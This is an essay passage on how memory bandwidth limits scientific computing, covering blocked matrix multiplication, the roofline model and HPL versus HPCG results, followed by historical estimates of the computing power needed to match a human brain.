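In 1988, Jack Dongarra and colleagues added routines that multiply a matrix by a vector. Computing y = Ax + y for an n-by-n matrix takes 2n² operations, because each of the n² entries of A is used in one multiplication and one addition. The processor moves those n² entries and another 3n numbers for the vectors. When n is large, the 3n numbers are negligible, and the ratio of operations to numbers moved is close to 2. It can't exceed 2, because each entry of A is used in only those two operations.

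The 1990 routines multiply two matrices. Each of the n² entries of C = AB + C needs n multiplications and n additions, so the total is 2n³ operations. Reading A, B and C and writing the new C moves 4n² numbers. The ratio of operations to numbers moved is 2n³/4n² = n/2, which grows with the size of the matrices.

| Routine | Year | Operations | Numbers moved | Operations per number moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
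| Scaled vector addition | 1979 | 2n | 3n | 2/3 |
| Matrix times vector | 1988 | 2n² | n² + 3n | about 2 |
| Matrix times matrix | 1990 | 2n³ | 4n² | n/2 |

Lee's *Introduction to BLAS/LAPACK* gives the running time as the time for the arithmetic alone multiplied by 1 + t_mem/(q × t_comp), where t_mem is the time to move one number, t_comp is the time for one operation, and q is the number of operations per number moved. If moving a number takes ten times as long as an operation, scaled vector addition takes 16 times as long as its arithmetic alone, and multiplying a matrix by a vector takes six times as long. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes only 2% longer than its arithmetic alone.

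Scientists more often need to solve a large set of equations than to multiply two matrices. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, doesn't look like matrix multiplication. The program subtracts multiples of the first equation from the others to remove the first unknown, then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown, and so on. Each removal changes almost every number in the rest of the matrix. For each number, the processor reads it, does one multiplication and one subtraction, and writes the result back. That is one operation per number moved, hardly better than adding vectors. LINPACK, the standard library of the 1980s, worked this way.

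Its successor LAPACK, first released in 1992, reorganised the method around matrix products. It takes a panel of, say, 64 columns and works out the eliminations within it, then applies all 64 to the rest of the matrix in a single matrix product. Each number outside the panel undergoes 128 operations for one read and one write, so the ratio of operations to memory accesses rises from 1 to 64. With 10,000 equations, the program makes 157 passes over the remaining matrix instead of 10,000. The work inside each panel is still slow, but it is a small share of the total. The arithmetic is nearly the same but in a different order, and the answers differ only by rounding.

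This is the clearest success for larger operations in scientific computing. Specialists spent years rewriting one algorithm after another so that matrix products made up most of the computation.

### How blocking works

The ratio of n/2 assumes that each number moves only once, which requires a fast memory large enough for all three matrices. Without that, a matrix product can be as slow as its smaller relatives. The obvious program computes one entry of C at a time by taking a row of A and a column of B, multiplying them number by number and adding up. Even if the row stays in the cache, the program has to fetch every column of B again for each new row. It moves about n³ numbers for 2n³ operations, and the ratio is back to 2. Simply asking for a larger operation therefore saves nothing. The saving comes from blocking, which means doing the multiplication in pieces that fit in fast memory:

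1. Cut all three matrices into square blocks with b numbers on a side, small enough for three blocks to fit in fast memory.
2. Load one block of C.
3. Load the first block from the matching row of blocks in A and the first from the matching column of blocks in B. Multiply them and add the result to the block of C.
4. Replace those blocks of A and B with the next pair, and continue until the row and column run out.
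5. Write the finished block of C back to main memory and start on another.

When A and B are four-by-four matrices, computing one entry of their product C requires four numbers from each. Computing four entries separately therefore means fetching 32 numbers. If the four entries form a two-by-two block, they share two rows of A and two columns of B, which hold only 16 numbers, so computing them together halves the traffic. In general, computing C in b-by-b blocks divides the traffic by b.

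C has (n/b)² blocks in total. Each needs n/b pairs of blocks from A and B, and each pair contains 2b² numbers. Computing all of C therefore moves 2n³/b numbers from A and B, plus 2n² to read and write C itself. When n is much larger than b, the ratio of operations to numbers moved is close to b.

A cache of 32 kilobytes holds 4,096 numbers of eight bytes. Three blocks fit if each has up to 36 numbers on a side, so blocking raises the ratio from 2 to about 36. Real machines have several caches of increasing size, so a good library divides the matrices into nested blocks sized to fit each cache.

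### The roofline model

In 2009, Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson put the relation between arithmetic and bandwidth into a formula that programmers now use routinely:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

The roofline model takes its name from the shape of its graph. Attainable speed rises with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the processor's peak, then stays flat.

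Suppose a hypothetical chip has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second) and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, and works on two-byte numbers. The slope meets the flat part at 1,000/4 = 250 operations per byte, or 500 operations per number. A computation that does fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic circuits idle.

| Computation | Operations per number | Operations per byte | Bandwidth × intensity (TFLOP/s) | Attainable speed (TFLOP/s) |
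|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled vector addition | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Matrix times vector | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Matrix times matrix, n = 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,000 |

The same chip is 750 times faster at multiplying large matrices than at adding vectors. The figure for the matrix product assumes again that each number moves once, and the three matrices take up about 100 megabytes. If they don't fit in fast memory, blocks with 1,024 numbers on a side take up about 6 megabytes and still give about 800 operations per number, enough to reach the peak. (The model gives only an upper limit. It leaves out latency and the traffic between processors, so real programs run somewhat slower.)

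These figures are close to those of real chips. In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon list 2,250 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth for Nvidia's B200, or 281 operations per byte. For Nvidia's Vera Rubin of 2026, they list 4,000 TFLOP/s and 22 terabytes per second, or 182 operations per byte. Bandwidth therefore grew faster than 16-bit arithmetic speed between these generations. That fits the view that the memory wall depended largely on what buyers would pay for, since the makers of AI systems now pay for bandwidth. Dongarra and colleagues still call energy and data movement the scarce resources in computing today, because moving numbers now takes more energy than doing arithmetic on them.

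### A limit on what larger operations can save

Larger blocks reduce traffic but need more fast memory. In 1981, Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved a limit on how much traffic a given amount of fast memory can save. If the fast memory holds M numbers, any program that multiplies n×n matrices in the standard way has to move at least on the order of n³/√M numbers, whatever order it does the work in.

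A geometric argument shows why. Each of the n³ multiplications corresponds to a small cube inside a large cube that has n small cubes along each side. The small cube at position (i, j, k) represents the product of the entry of A in row i, column k and the entry of B in row k, column j. This product is added to the entry of C in row i, column j. For any collection of small cubes, the entries of A that it needs form its shadow on one face of the large cube, and the entries of B and C form its shadows on two other faces. By the Loomis–Whitney inequality, a collection with shadows of areas S1, S2 and S3 contains at most √(S1 × S2 × S3) cubes.

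The run can be divided into stages, in each of which the machine moves M numbers. During a stage it can use only the M numbers already in fast memory and the M it moves, so no shadow is larger than 2M. Each stage therefore contains at most (2M)^1.5 multiplications, or about 2.8 × M^1.5. The machine needs at least n³/(2.8 × M^1.5) stages to do all n³ multiplications. Since each stage moves M numbers, the total traffic is at least about n³/(2.8 × √M).

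The blocked method moves about 3.5 × n³/√M numbers when its blocks are as large as possible. That is within a factor of ten of the limit, and later work closed most of the gap. That limit doesn't apply to Strassen's method and others that use fewer than n³ multiplications, but they have similar limits.

If engineers double a chip's arithmetic speed without increasing its bandwidth, programmers need twice as many operations per number to keep the chip busy. Because of the square root, that takes four times as much fast memory. At the National Research Council's rates of growth, the cache would have to grow by about 67% a year, or 170-fold in a decade, just to keep matrix products at full speed. Caches did grow from kilobytes to megabytes over this period, as HPCwire noted. Larger operations therefore made up for scarce bandwidth only because manufacturers also kept enlarging the cache.

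### Problems with little reuse

Many computations reuse data far less than a matrix product does, and the rankings of the world's fastest computers show how much this matters. TOP500, which publishes the rankings, uses a benchmark called High Performance Linpack (HPL) for its main list. HPL solves a huge set of equations in which every unknown may appear in every equation. The matrix is dense, meaning that nearly all its entries are non-zero, and programs can use blocked elimination.

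TOP500 also publishes results for a second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG). Its equations are like those for heat spreading through a solid, where the temperature at each point depends directly only on the points next to it. Each equation involves at most 27 of the many millions of unknowns, so the matrix is sparse, meaning almost all of its entries are zero. The program stores only the non-zero entries and repeatedly multiplies the matrix by a vector to improve its guess. For each entry, it fetches eight bytes for the value and four for a label that records the column, then does one multiplication and one addition. This works out to a sixth of an operation per byte. The matrix is far too large to stay in the cache between rounds, so the program has to fetch it from memory again each time.

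The Chinese machine LineShine again ranks first on both benchmarks in the latest list from TOP500 (2026), published in November. It reached 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s), about 80% of its theoretical peak according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On HPCG it reached 0.022 exaflop/s, or 0.8% of the peak. The ten leading machines haven't changed since June, when TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) listed both scores.

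| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan, United States | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier, United States | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora, United States | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

After more than thirty years of blocked algorithms, LineShine, the fastest computer in the world, does about 1% as much useful arithmetic on a sparse problem as on a dense one. Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's speed on HPL, the dense benchmark, but nearly three quarters of its speed on HPCG, the sparse one, because its designers gave its processors unusually fast memory. When scarce bandwidth limits problems like HPCG, the usual solution is to buy more bandwidth.

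So it matters which benchmark more closely resembles ordinary scientific work. In *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing*, Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues (2023) say that memory bandwidth limits most supercomputing workloads. They attribute the success of graphics processors in science mainly to their fast memory. Most of these researchers work at the Japanese institute that runs Fugaku, so they have some stake in this view, but the HPCG scores support it.

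Scattered data make the bandwidth shortage worse. An ordinary processor fetches memory in chunks of 64 to 128 bytes. The National Research Council calculated that a program wastes fifteen sixteenths of the bandwidth if it needs only one eight-byte number from a 128-byte chunk. This often happens in sparse problems with an irregular layout.

Programmers can partly compensate for scarce bandwidth with communication-avoiding algorithms, which do some extra arithmetic in order to move less data. Suppose a program updates a flat grid in which each cell's next value depends on its immediate neighbours. To update a patch of 100 by 100 cells, it has to load a patch of 102 by 102, or 10,404 numbers, so three updates require loading about 31,000. Alternatively, the program can load a patch of 106 by 106 once, or 11,236 numbers, and do all three updates on it. The usable area shrinks by one cell on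 every side with each update, leaving exactly 100 by 100 cells at the end. Neighbouring patches repeat some of each other's work along the edges, which adds about 4% to the arithmetic, but the program loads only a little over a third as many numbers.

The trick is harder to use in the method behind HPCG. After each round, that method adds up results from the entire machine to calculate how to adjust its estimate, so no processor can get far ahead of the others. Programmers can rearrange the method to combine several rounds, but this may make it less numerically accurate.

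### Coarser models in scientific codes

A program that can't reuse its numbers more often may be able to manage with fewer of them. For two clusters of a thousand stars each, a table of how strongly every star in one cluster pulls on every star in the other has a million entries. Most of that detail is redundant when the clusters are far apart. Treating two equal stars at distances of 99 and 101 as if both were at 100 gives an error of only 0.03% in their combined pull. For stars at distances of 1 and 3, the same shortcut gives less than half of the true pull.

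Low-rank compression applies this idea to matrices. The program replaces the table of a million entries with two smaller tables, one 1,000 by 10 and the other 10 by 1,000, whose product is close to the original. Together they hold 20,000 numbers, a fiftieth as many. In 1999, the mathematician Wolfgang Hackbusch introduced hierarchical matrices, a scheme that heavily compresses the blocks for distant groups and keeps those for close neighbours in full. Many physics and engineering codes now use similar schemes.

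Compression saves time in a different way from blocking. Multiplying the compressed block by a vector takes about 40,000 operations on 20,000 numbers, which is still two operations per number, so the arithmetic intensity hasn't improved. The program runs faster because it does fewer operations on fewer numbers, but the compression introduces an error. In problems like gravity, mathematicians can bound that error in advance from the distance between the groups and the number of columns in the smaller tables.

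Programmers can also store each number less precisely, and sometimes they can recover the lost accuracy afterwards. To solve 3x = 1 with only two digits of precision, a program might start with x = 0.33. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.99, which is 0.01 short. Solving 3d = 0.01 to two digits gives a correction of 0.0033, so the improved answer is 0.3333. Each round adds two more correct digits, although each division is accurate to only two. Another TOP500 benchmark, HPL-MxP, solves dense equations in this way. El Capitan is 9.2 times faster on it than on ordinary HPL, while TOP500 reports a factor of 3.6 for LineShine, which lacks special circuits for low-precision arithmetic. Much of the gain therefore comes from faster arithmetic as well as from moving less data. The method requires a quick way to check the answer, which equations always provide, since a program can substitute the solution back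 in and calculate the error.

Weather forecasting has gone much further in replacing detail. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and computes the physics of each one step by step. Dongarra and colleagues describe neural networks trained on 40 years of past weather that produce a ten-day forecast in seconds instead of hours, with results competitive with those of the leading European centre on standard measures. These networks match the simulation's output without following its procedure. According to the same account, however, they can't predict rare events such as tornadoes, which fine-grained simulations now can. Matsuoka and colleagues suggest a reason. A network can exploit the particular ranges that typical inputs fall within, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed outside them.

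### Letting a compiler arrange the data

The BLAS already let programmers write at a higher level, since a scientist could call for a matrix product and leave the blocking to whoever wrote the library. This works only for operations the library includes. Halide, a language for image processing that Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and colleagues introduced in 2012, extends the idea to new programs. The programmer writes an algorithm, which defines each pixel of the result, and a separate schedule, which sets the order in which to compute the pixels and where to keep intermediate results. The compiler combines the two into machine code.

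Blurring a photograph of 10 million pixels is a simple example. The program averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours, then averages those results with the ones above and below. Two schedules give the same picture. The first finishes the horizontal averages for the entire photograph before starting the vertical ones. The intermediate picture is too big for the cache, so the processor reads 10 million numbers, writes 10 million, reads them back and writes the final 10 million. The second schedule works in strips of 32 rows. For each strip, it computes the 34 rows of horizontal averages it needs, keeps them in the cache and uses them immediately. It moves about 21 million numbers instead of 40 million, but does 6% more work in the horizontal step.

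In an ordinary language, switching from one arrangement to the other means rewriting the loops and risking new errors each time. In Halide, it means changing a line or two of the schedule without changing the algorithm. A programmer can therefore try many arrangements in an afternoon, or have a program search for a good one. The reduction in traffic still comes from doing more with each number while it is in the cache, but the higher-level language makes it easier to find an arrangement that does this. A higher-level language doesn't help by itself, since Moravec's interpreted Lisp was also one and needed more hardware.

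### From matrices to brains

The strongest support here for the conjecture about minds is that programs can reach the same result with different amounts of data traffic. In the example with blocks of 1,024, a blocked matrix product gives the same answer as the obvious program but moves several hundred times fewer numbers. A count of the signals that pass between neurons therefore describes one particular machine and doesn't set a minimum for every machine that could do the same job.

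A faithful emulation would benefit least from this. At each time step, it uses the strength of each connection between neurons for an operation or two, and it can't begin the next step until the signals from the current one have arrived. This pattern resembles multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. The workload is therefore much closer to HPCG than to HPL, which fits the hardware bottlenecks that Zanichelli and colleagues reported. An operator could improve the ratio of operations to data fetched by running many copies of one brain side by side, fetching each connection strength once and using it for every copy. But brains change their connections as they learn, so the copies would soon need separate data.

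A designer who doesn't have to follow the brain's procedure can look for a method built from large matrix products. Scarce bandwidth is therefore a practical reason to prefer methods unlike the brain's, apart from the question of whether copying the brain is necessary. There is no guarantee that a suitable method exists, because understanding a sentence, unlike solving equations, has no exact definition to start from.

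Coarser models could help even an emulation by replacing groups of neurons with summaries, as an astronomer replaces a distant cluster with a single mass. The astronomer can calculate the error from the distance, but no such formula exists for neurons, because a distant connection may matter as much as a nearby one and a small difference in timing can decide whether a cell fires. Researchers also cannot check a summarised brain quickly, the way they can check a solution by putting it back into an equation. They have to build one and test whether it still thinks as well as the original. The tests have to include unfamiliar problems as well as ordinary ones, because the weather networks do well on typical days but miss tornadoes.

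## 1997 to 2020: estimates of the computing power that matches a brain

Nobody had a working model of a whole brain to test, so researchers had to estimate indirectly how much computing power the brain's work requires. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Some of this spread comes from uncertainty about neurons, but most comes from the level of detail at which each researcher described the brain's work. A program that finds the edges in a picture needs far less power than one that reproduces every nerve pulse involved, and one that tracks individual molecules needs vastly more still.

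### Scaling up from the retina

Two decades after his first attempt, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started again from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As in 1976, he counted a million fibres in the optic nerve and about ten images a second. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer doing the retina's job would need

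1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would require 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each of 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this probably wasn't enough to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, so each group would get a million instructions a second. His estimate therefore assumes that a coarser model would work for the entire brain, although robot vision researchers had built one only for the retina's simplest jobs.

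The scaling factor is uncertain too. The philosopher Carlsmith (2020) compared several in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* By one measurement the retina has a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another). Moravec's figure for the retina scales up to between 10^12 and 10^15, depending on which ratio is used.

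Changing the retina's task makes a bigger difference. Researchers had trained two artificial neural networks to predict the pulses that retinal cells send down the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimated that running them for a million fibres would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling this up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The retina does do more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. But nobody had established how small a network could make these predictions, and image-recognition networks that do much more than find edges run on about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave the high figures little weight.

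Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He considered it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the closeness of the match as support for his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If it were one part in 3,000, the same match would imply that a brain performs 10^16 instructions a second, so the result fits almost any estimate.

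### Counting synapses

The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted the signals between neurons instead:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second.

He put this at 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He thought the true value could hardly be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seemed to contain much redundancy.

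The weakest number in Bostrom's estimate is the 100 signals a second. Sandberg points out that if neurons averaged more than 3.1 pulses a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith puts the average between 0.1 and 1. At one signal a second and one operation per signal, Bostrom's count falls to 5 × 10^14, within a factor of five of Moravec's estimate. The firing rate alone accounts for a factor of 100 in the gap between the two estimates, which Bostrom had explained by redundancy.

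Redundancy in the brain could lower the figure further. Bostrom noted that large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. If 1,000 unreliable neurons all encode the same brightness, averaging their signals cuts the random error by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. A computer can store the brightness as one accurate number. Bostrom expected that once researchers knew how to connect artificial neurons as the brain does, they could replace whole modules of 1,000 neurons with something that needs less computation.

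Recordings from living brains give this idea some support. Carlsmith cites 2017 work by Wärnberg and Kumar suggesting that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. He put this at the top of his list of things to investigate further, since it might greatly reduce the estimates. The finding is still a long way from a working replacement, because laboratory animals mostly do very simple tasks, and a network that varies in ten ways during a simple task may vary in others during a harder one.

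Bostrom also cautioned that engineers might have to build a whole brain before they could design the modules that need less computing power. A coarser model might then reduce the computing power needed for later artificial brains, but not for the first one to reach human-level AI.

### What more detail costs

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of biological detail. Carlsmith reports most of their figures, and the figure for electrophysiology follows from a comparison in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Drexler.

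| What the emulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their pulses (a spiking neural network) | 10^18 |
| Electrical processes within each neuron (electrophysiology) | 10^22 |
| The cell's chemistry as well (the metabolome) | 10^25 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These estimates are very rough. Carlsmith doubts the 10^18, because multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 FLOP and 1,000 time steps a second, as the method used for the other rows would require, gives 10^19. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants favoured a level between the spiking network and the metabolome, a range that spans a factor of ten million in computing power. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

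The estimates depend on how often a program updates each synapse as well as on the anatomy. A program can update every synapse every millisecond, or update each one only when a pulse arrives, which is about once a second or less. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and one FLOP per update, updating every millisecond takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times as much as updating only when pulses arrive.

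Models of a single neuron show in detail how a coarser description saves work. The Hodgkin–Huxley model follows the voltage across the cell's membrane, along with three quantities that describe how far the membrane's channels for sodium and potassium have opened. Izhikevich's model keeps the voltage v but replaces the channels with one "recovery" variable u, which makes the cell harder to excite as it rises:

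change in v per millisecond = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

change in u per millisecond = a(bv − u)

Here I is the input current, and a and b are constants that depend on the cell type. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program records a pulse, resets v to a low value and raises u.

Suppose v is −65, u is −13 and I is 10. Then 0.04v² is 169 and 5v is −325, so v rises by 169 − 325 + 140 + 13 + 10 = 7, to −58. With typical constants (a = 0.02 and b = 0.2), v climbs to about −50, −38 and −7 over the next three milliseconds. In the following millisecond, v passes 30 and the cell fires, although the program has not calculated any flow of sodium or potassium.

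Simulating one millisecond of a neuron's activity takes about 1,200 FLOP with the Hodgkin–Huxley model and 13 with the Izhikevich model. Sandberg treats these figures as if both models used one-millisecond steps, but Carlsmith notes that Hodgkin–Huxley uses ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds, at 120 FLOP each. Izhikevich's simpler equations therefore reduce the computation by a factor of about nine, and its longer steps reduce it by another factor of ten. For 100 billion neurons, Hodgkin–Huxley requires 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s and Izhikevich requires 1.3 × 10^15. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley total more than is necessary for the brain's tasks and the Izhikevich total a decent default.

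In these versions, both models treat the neuron as a single point. Real neurons receive signals through branches called dendrites, which may also do some processing. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, including its dendrites. They needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which would come to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. When they removed the effects of one kind of receptor from the detailed model, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

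Carlsmith was not persuaded that a brain needs this much computing power. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might work. The power needed to predict something also doesn't measure what that thing can do. Forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, for example, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. This is a good reply if the aim is to match the brain's abilities. It helps much less if the aim is to emulate the neuron, because the prediction then has to be right whether or not the neuron's complexity is useful.

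### Why a new kind of AI need not pay the brain's costs

Sandberg's 2016 essay responded to the physicist Lawrence Krauss's claim that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would use more than 10 trillion watts, while a brain uses about ten. Sandberg assumed that an operation uses 25 billionths of a joule on average, so Krauss's figure implies 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Graphics processors could already transcribe speech fairly well, but one that does 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s would have less than a ten-millionth of the computing power that Krauss's figure implies for a brain. Sandberg found it hard to believe that speech is such a tiny part of what a brain does.

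The brain's energy use can also set an upper limit on its computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit to get a limit of about 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second. At body temperature, the formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 joules, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10^21. An emulation at the level of the metabolome, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would do over a thousand times as many operations as the corrected limit allows, so nearly all of its work would go into describing the brain's chemistry rather than anything the brain computes.

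A designer starting afresh can leave that work out and also use methods that a brain can't. Sandberg's example is matrix inversion, which some artificial networks use to calculate the best strengths for their connections. Neurons can't do this directly, because each has access only to local signals. Evolution also had to make the brain out of living cells, in an organism that builds itself from the inside. The brain therefore proves that a system can think with that much computing power, but a designed system might need less.

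This argument supports the view that emulation is unnecessary, but it gives only mixed support to the idea that an AI can get by with less communication. Matrix inversion is useful because it combines numbers from the whole network, so the machine's advantage here comes from moving more data than neurons could.

### Comparing tasks with shares of the brain

Near the end of his report, Drexler asks whether a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, could exceed the basic capacity of a brain. He takes a task that a machine does about as well as people, estimates the computing power needed to do it at human speed, and divides that by the share of the brain that does something similar.

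One of his examples is Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that transcribes English and Mandarin with accuracy close to that of people. Following one speaker in real time takes about 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler estimates that the parts of the cortex that deal with hearing and the meaning of words make up more than 1% of the brain. If transcription took a tenth of that, it would use a thousandth of the brain, and the whole brain would be worth

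10^9 FLOP/s ÷ 1/1,000 = 10^12 FLOP/s.

On this estimate, Drexler's reference machine has a thousand times the capacity of a brain. His other examples put the brain's capacity somewhat higher.

| Task at human speed | Machine's cost (FLOP/s) | Guessed share of the brain | Implied whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 1/1,000 | 10^12 |
| Sorting images into 1,000 classes | 10^10 | 1/1,000 | 10^13 |
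| Translating a sentence a second | 10^11 | 1/100 | 10^13 |

Drexler says the shares are guesses, but they could be badly wrong without changing his conclusion. For the brain to exceed 10^15, transcription would have to use less than a millionth of it. A millionth of the brain is about 100,000 neurons, which is Moravec's figure for a housefly.

It's also unclear how to measure a share of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 80% of the neurons but only 10% of the mass. A more serious problem is that Drexler could use only tasks that machines could already do. If these need less computation than the brain's other tasks, scaling up from them will give too low an estimate for the whole brain. Someone can transcribe a sentence correctly without grasping why the speaker said it, and the tissue that works out the reason may do more computation per cubic centimetre.

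Drexler says his comparison roughly accounts for memory bandwidth, because he compares the cost of a task on one machine with the capacity of a similar machine. This works only if a brain-sized program would use bandwidth about as efficiently as the speech system does. A company that transcribes a thousand speakers at once can fetch each number in the network once and use it for all of them. A single mind working in real time has fewer chances to reuse data this way, so its processors might spend much more of their time waiting for data. Drexler doesn't estimate the data traffic separately, so his figures are better evidence of how much arithmetic a brain-sized program needs than of what complete machine could run it.

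### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for the tasks a brain can do. He gave the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the brain's signalling:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 pulses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per pulse = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

One FLOP is enough to add a pulse's effect to the voltage of the receiving neuron. A hundred FLOPs can also cover how that effect changes over time and some models of learning. Carlsmith argued that most of the brain's other signals would add little to the estimate, because they travel slowly or affect whole groups of cells at once.

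The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith also considered image-recognition networks, whose internal activity predicts about half of the explainable variation in the firing of some neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. He trusted the functional method less because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The limit method is the calculation from Landauer's principle.

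The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, starts from how fast signals move within the brain. The research group AI Impacts estimated that signals in a brain cross between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections a second. Engineers measure computers in the same way, by how many links of a network a machine can follow each second. The machines AI Impacts looked at followed about 1.7 billion links for every trillion FLOP. If the ratio is the same in a brain, the brain is equivalent to between about 10^16 and a few times 10^17 FLOP/s.

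That ratio is nearly 600 FLOP per signal, whereas the simplest version of the mechanistic method allows one. The 600 reflects how engineers build computers, with plenty of arithmetic and little communication, and doesn't measure how much arithmetic a nerve signal requires. The communication method may therefore greatly overstate the FLOP/s a brain needs. It also suggests that a computer built to carry the brain's traffic would have far more arithmetic capacity than it could use.

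Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He thought a sufficient amount plausibly lay between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He stressed that the evidence was far from conclusive.

A sufficient budget can be much larger than a necessary one. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when only one such bridge exists. The number of bricks in that bridge is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. He also tries the mechanistic method on Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip does about 10^14, so that estimate is too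 high by a factor of 200,000. An estimate based on counting synapses could also be too high, although nobody knows by how much.

Carlsmith's figures also assume that a machine has enough memory and communication to use its arithmetic circuits fully. He calls this a key limitation because, as he understands it, FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. For instance, Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the network's anatomy at every time step.

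For a direct simulation, this assumption understates the hardware needed. Suppose 10^15 pulses arrive at synapses every second, and for each one the machine fetches a one-byte connection strength and does one addition. A single Nvidia B200 could do the arithmetic, since its peak is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. But each chip can fetch only 8 × 10^12 bytes a second, so by the roofline model the job takes at least 125 chips. The real number would be higher, because the connection strengths would be scattered through memory.

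### The forecasts and what followed

Bostrom and Moravec both predicted when computers would reach their estimates. The fastest computer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching 10^14 would take about six doublings, and Bostrom assumed 12 to 18 months for each, so he expected it between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed that level by October 2005. Bostrom predicted that computers would reach his own figure of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, and by 2017 the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight did about that many operations a second. Moravec predicted that home computers would have the power of a brain before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in 2025, does about 10^14 FLOP/s, so he was right by his own estimate of the brain's power.

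These dates assume programs that keep the arithmetic circuits busy. The sparse benchmark HPCG more closely resembles a neuron-by-neuron emulation. LineShine leads TOP500's November 2026 HPCG list with 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is about a fifth of Bostrom's 10^17, two years after the last date he gave for reaching it.

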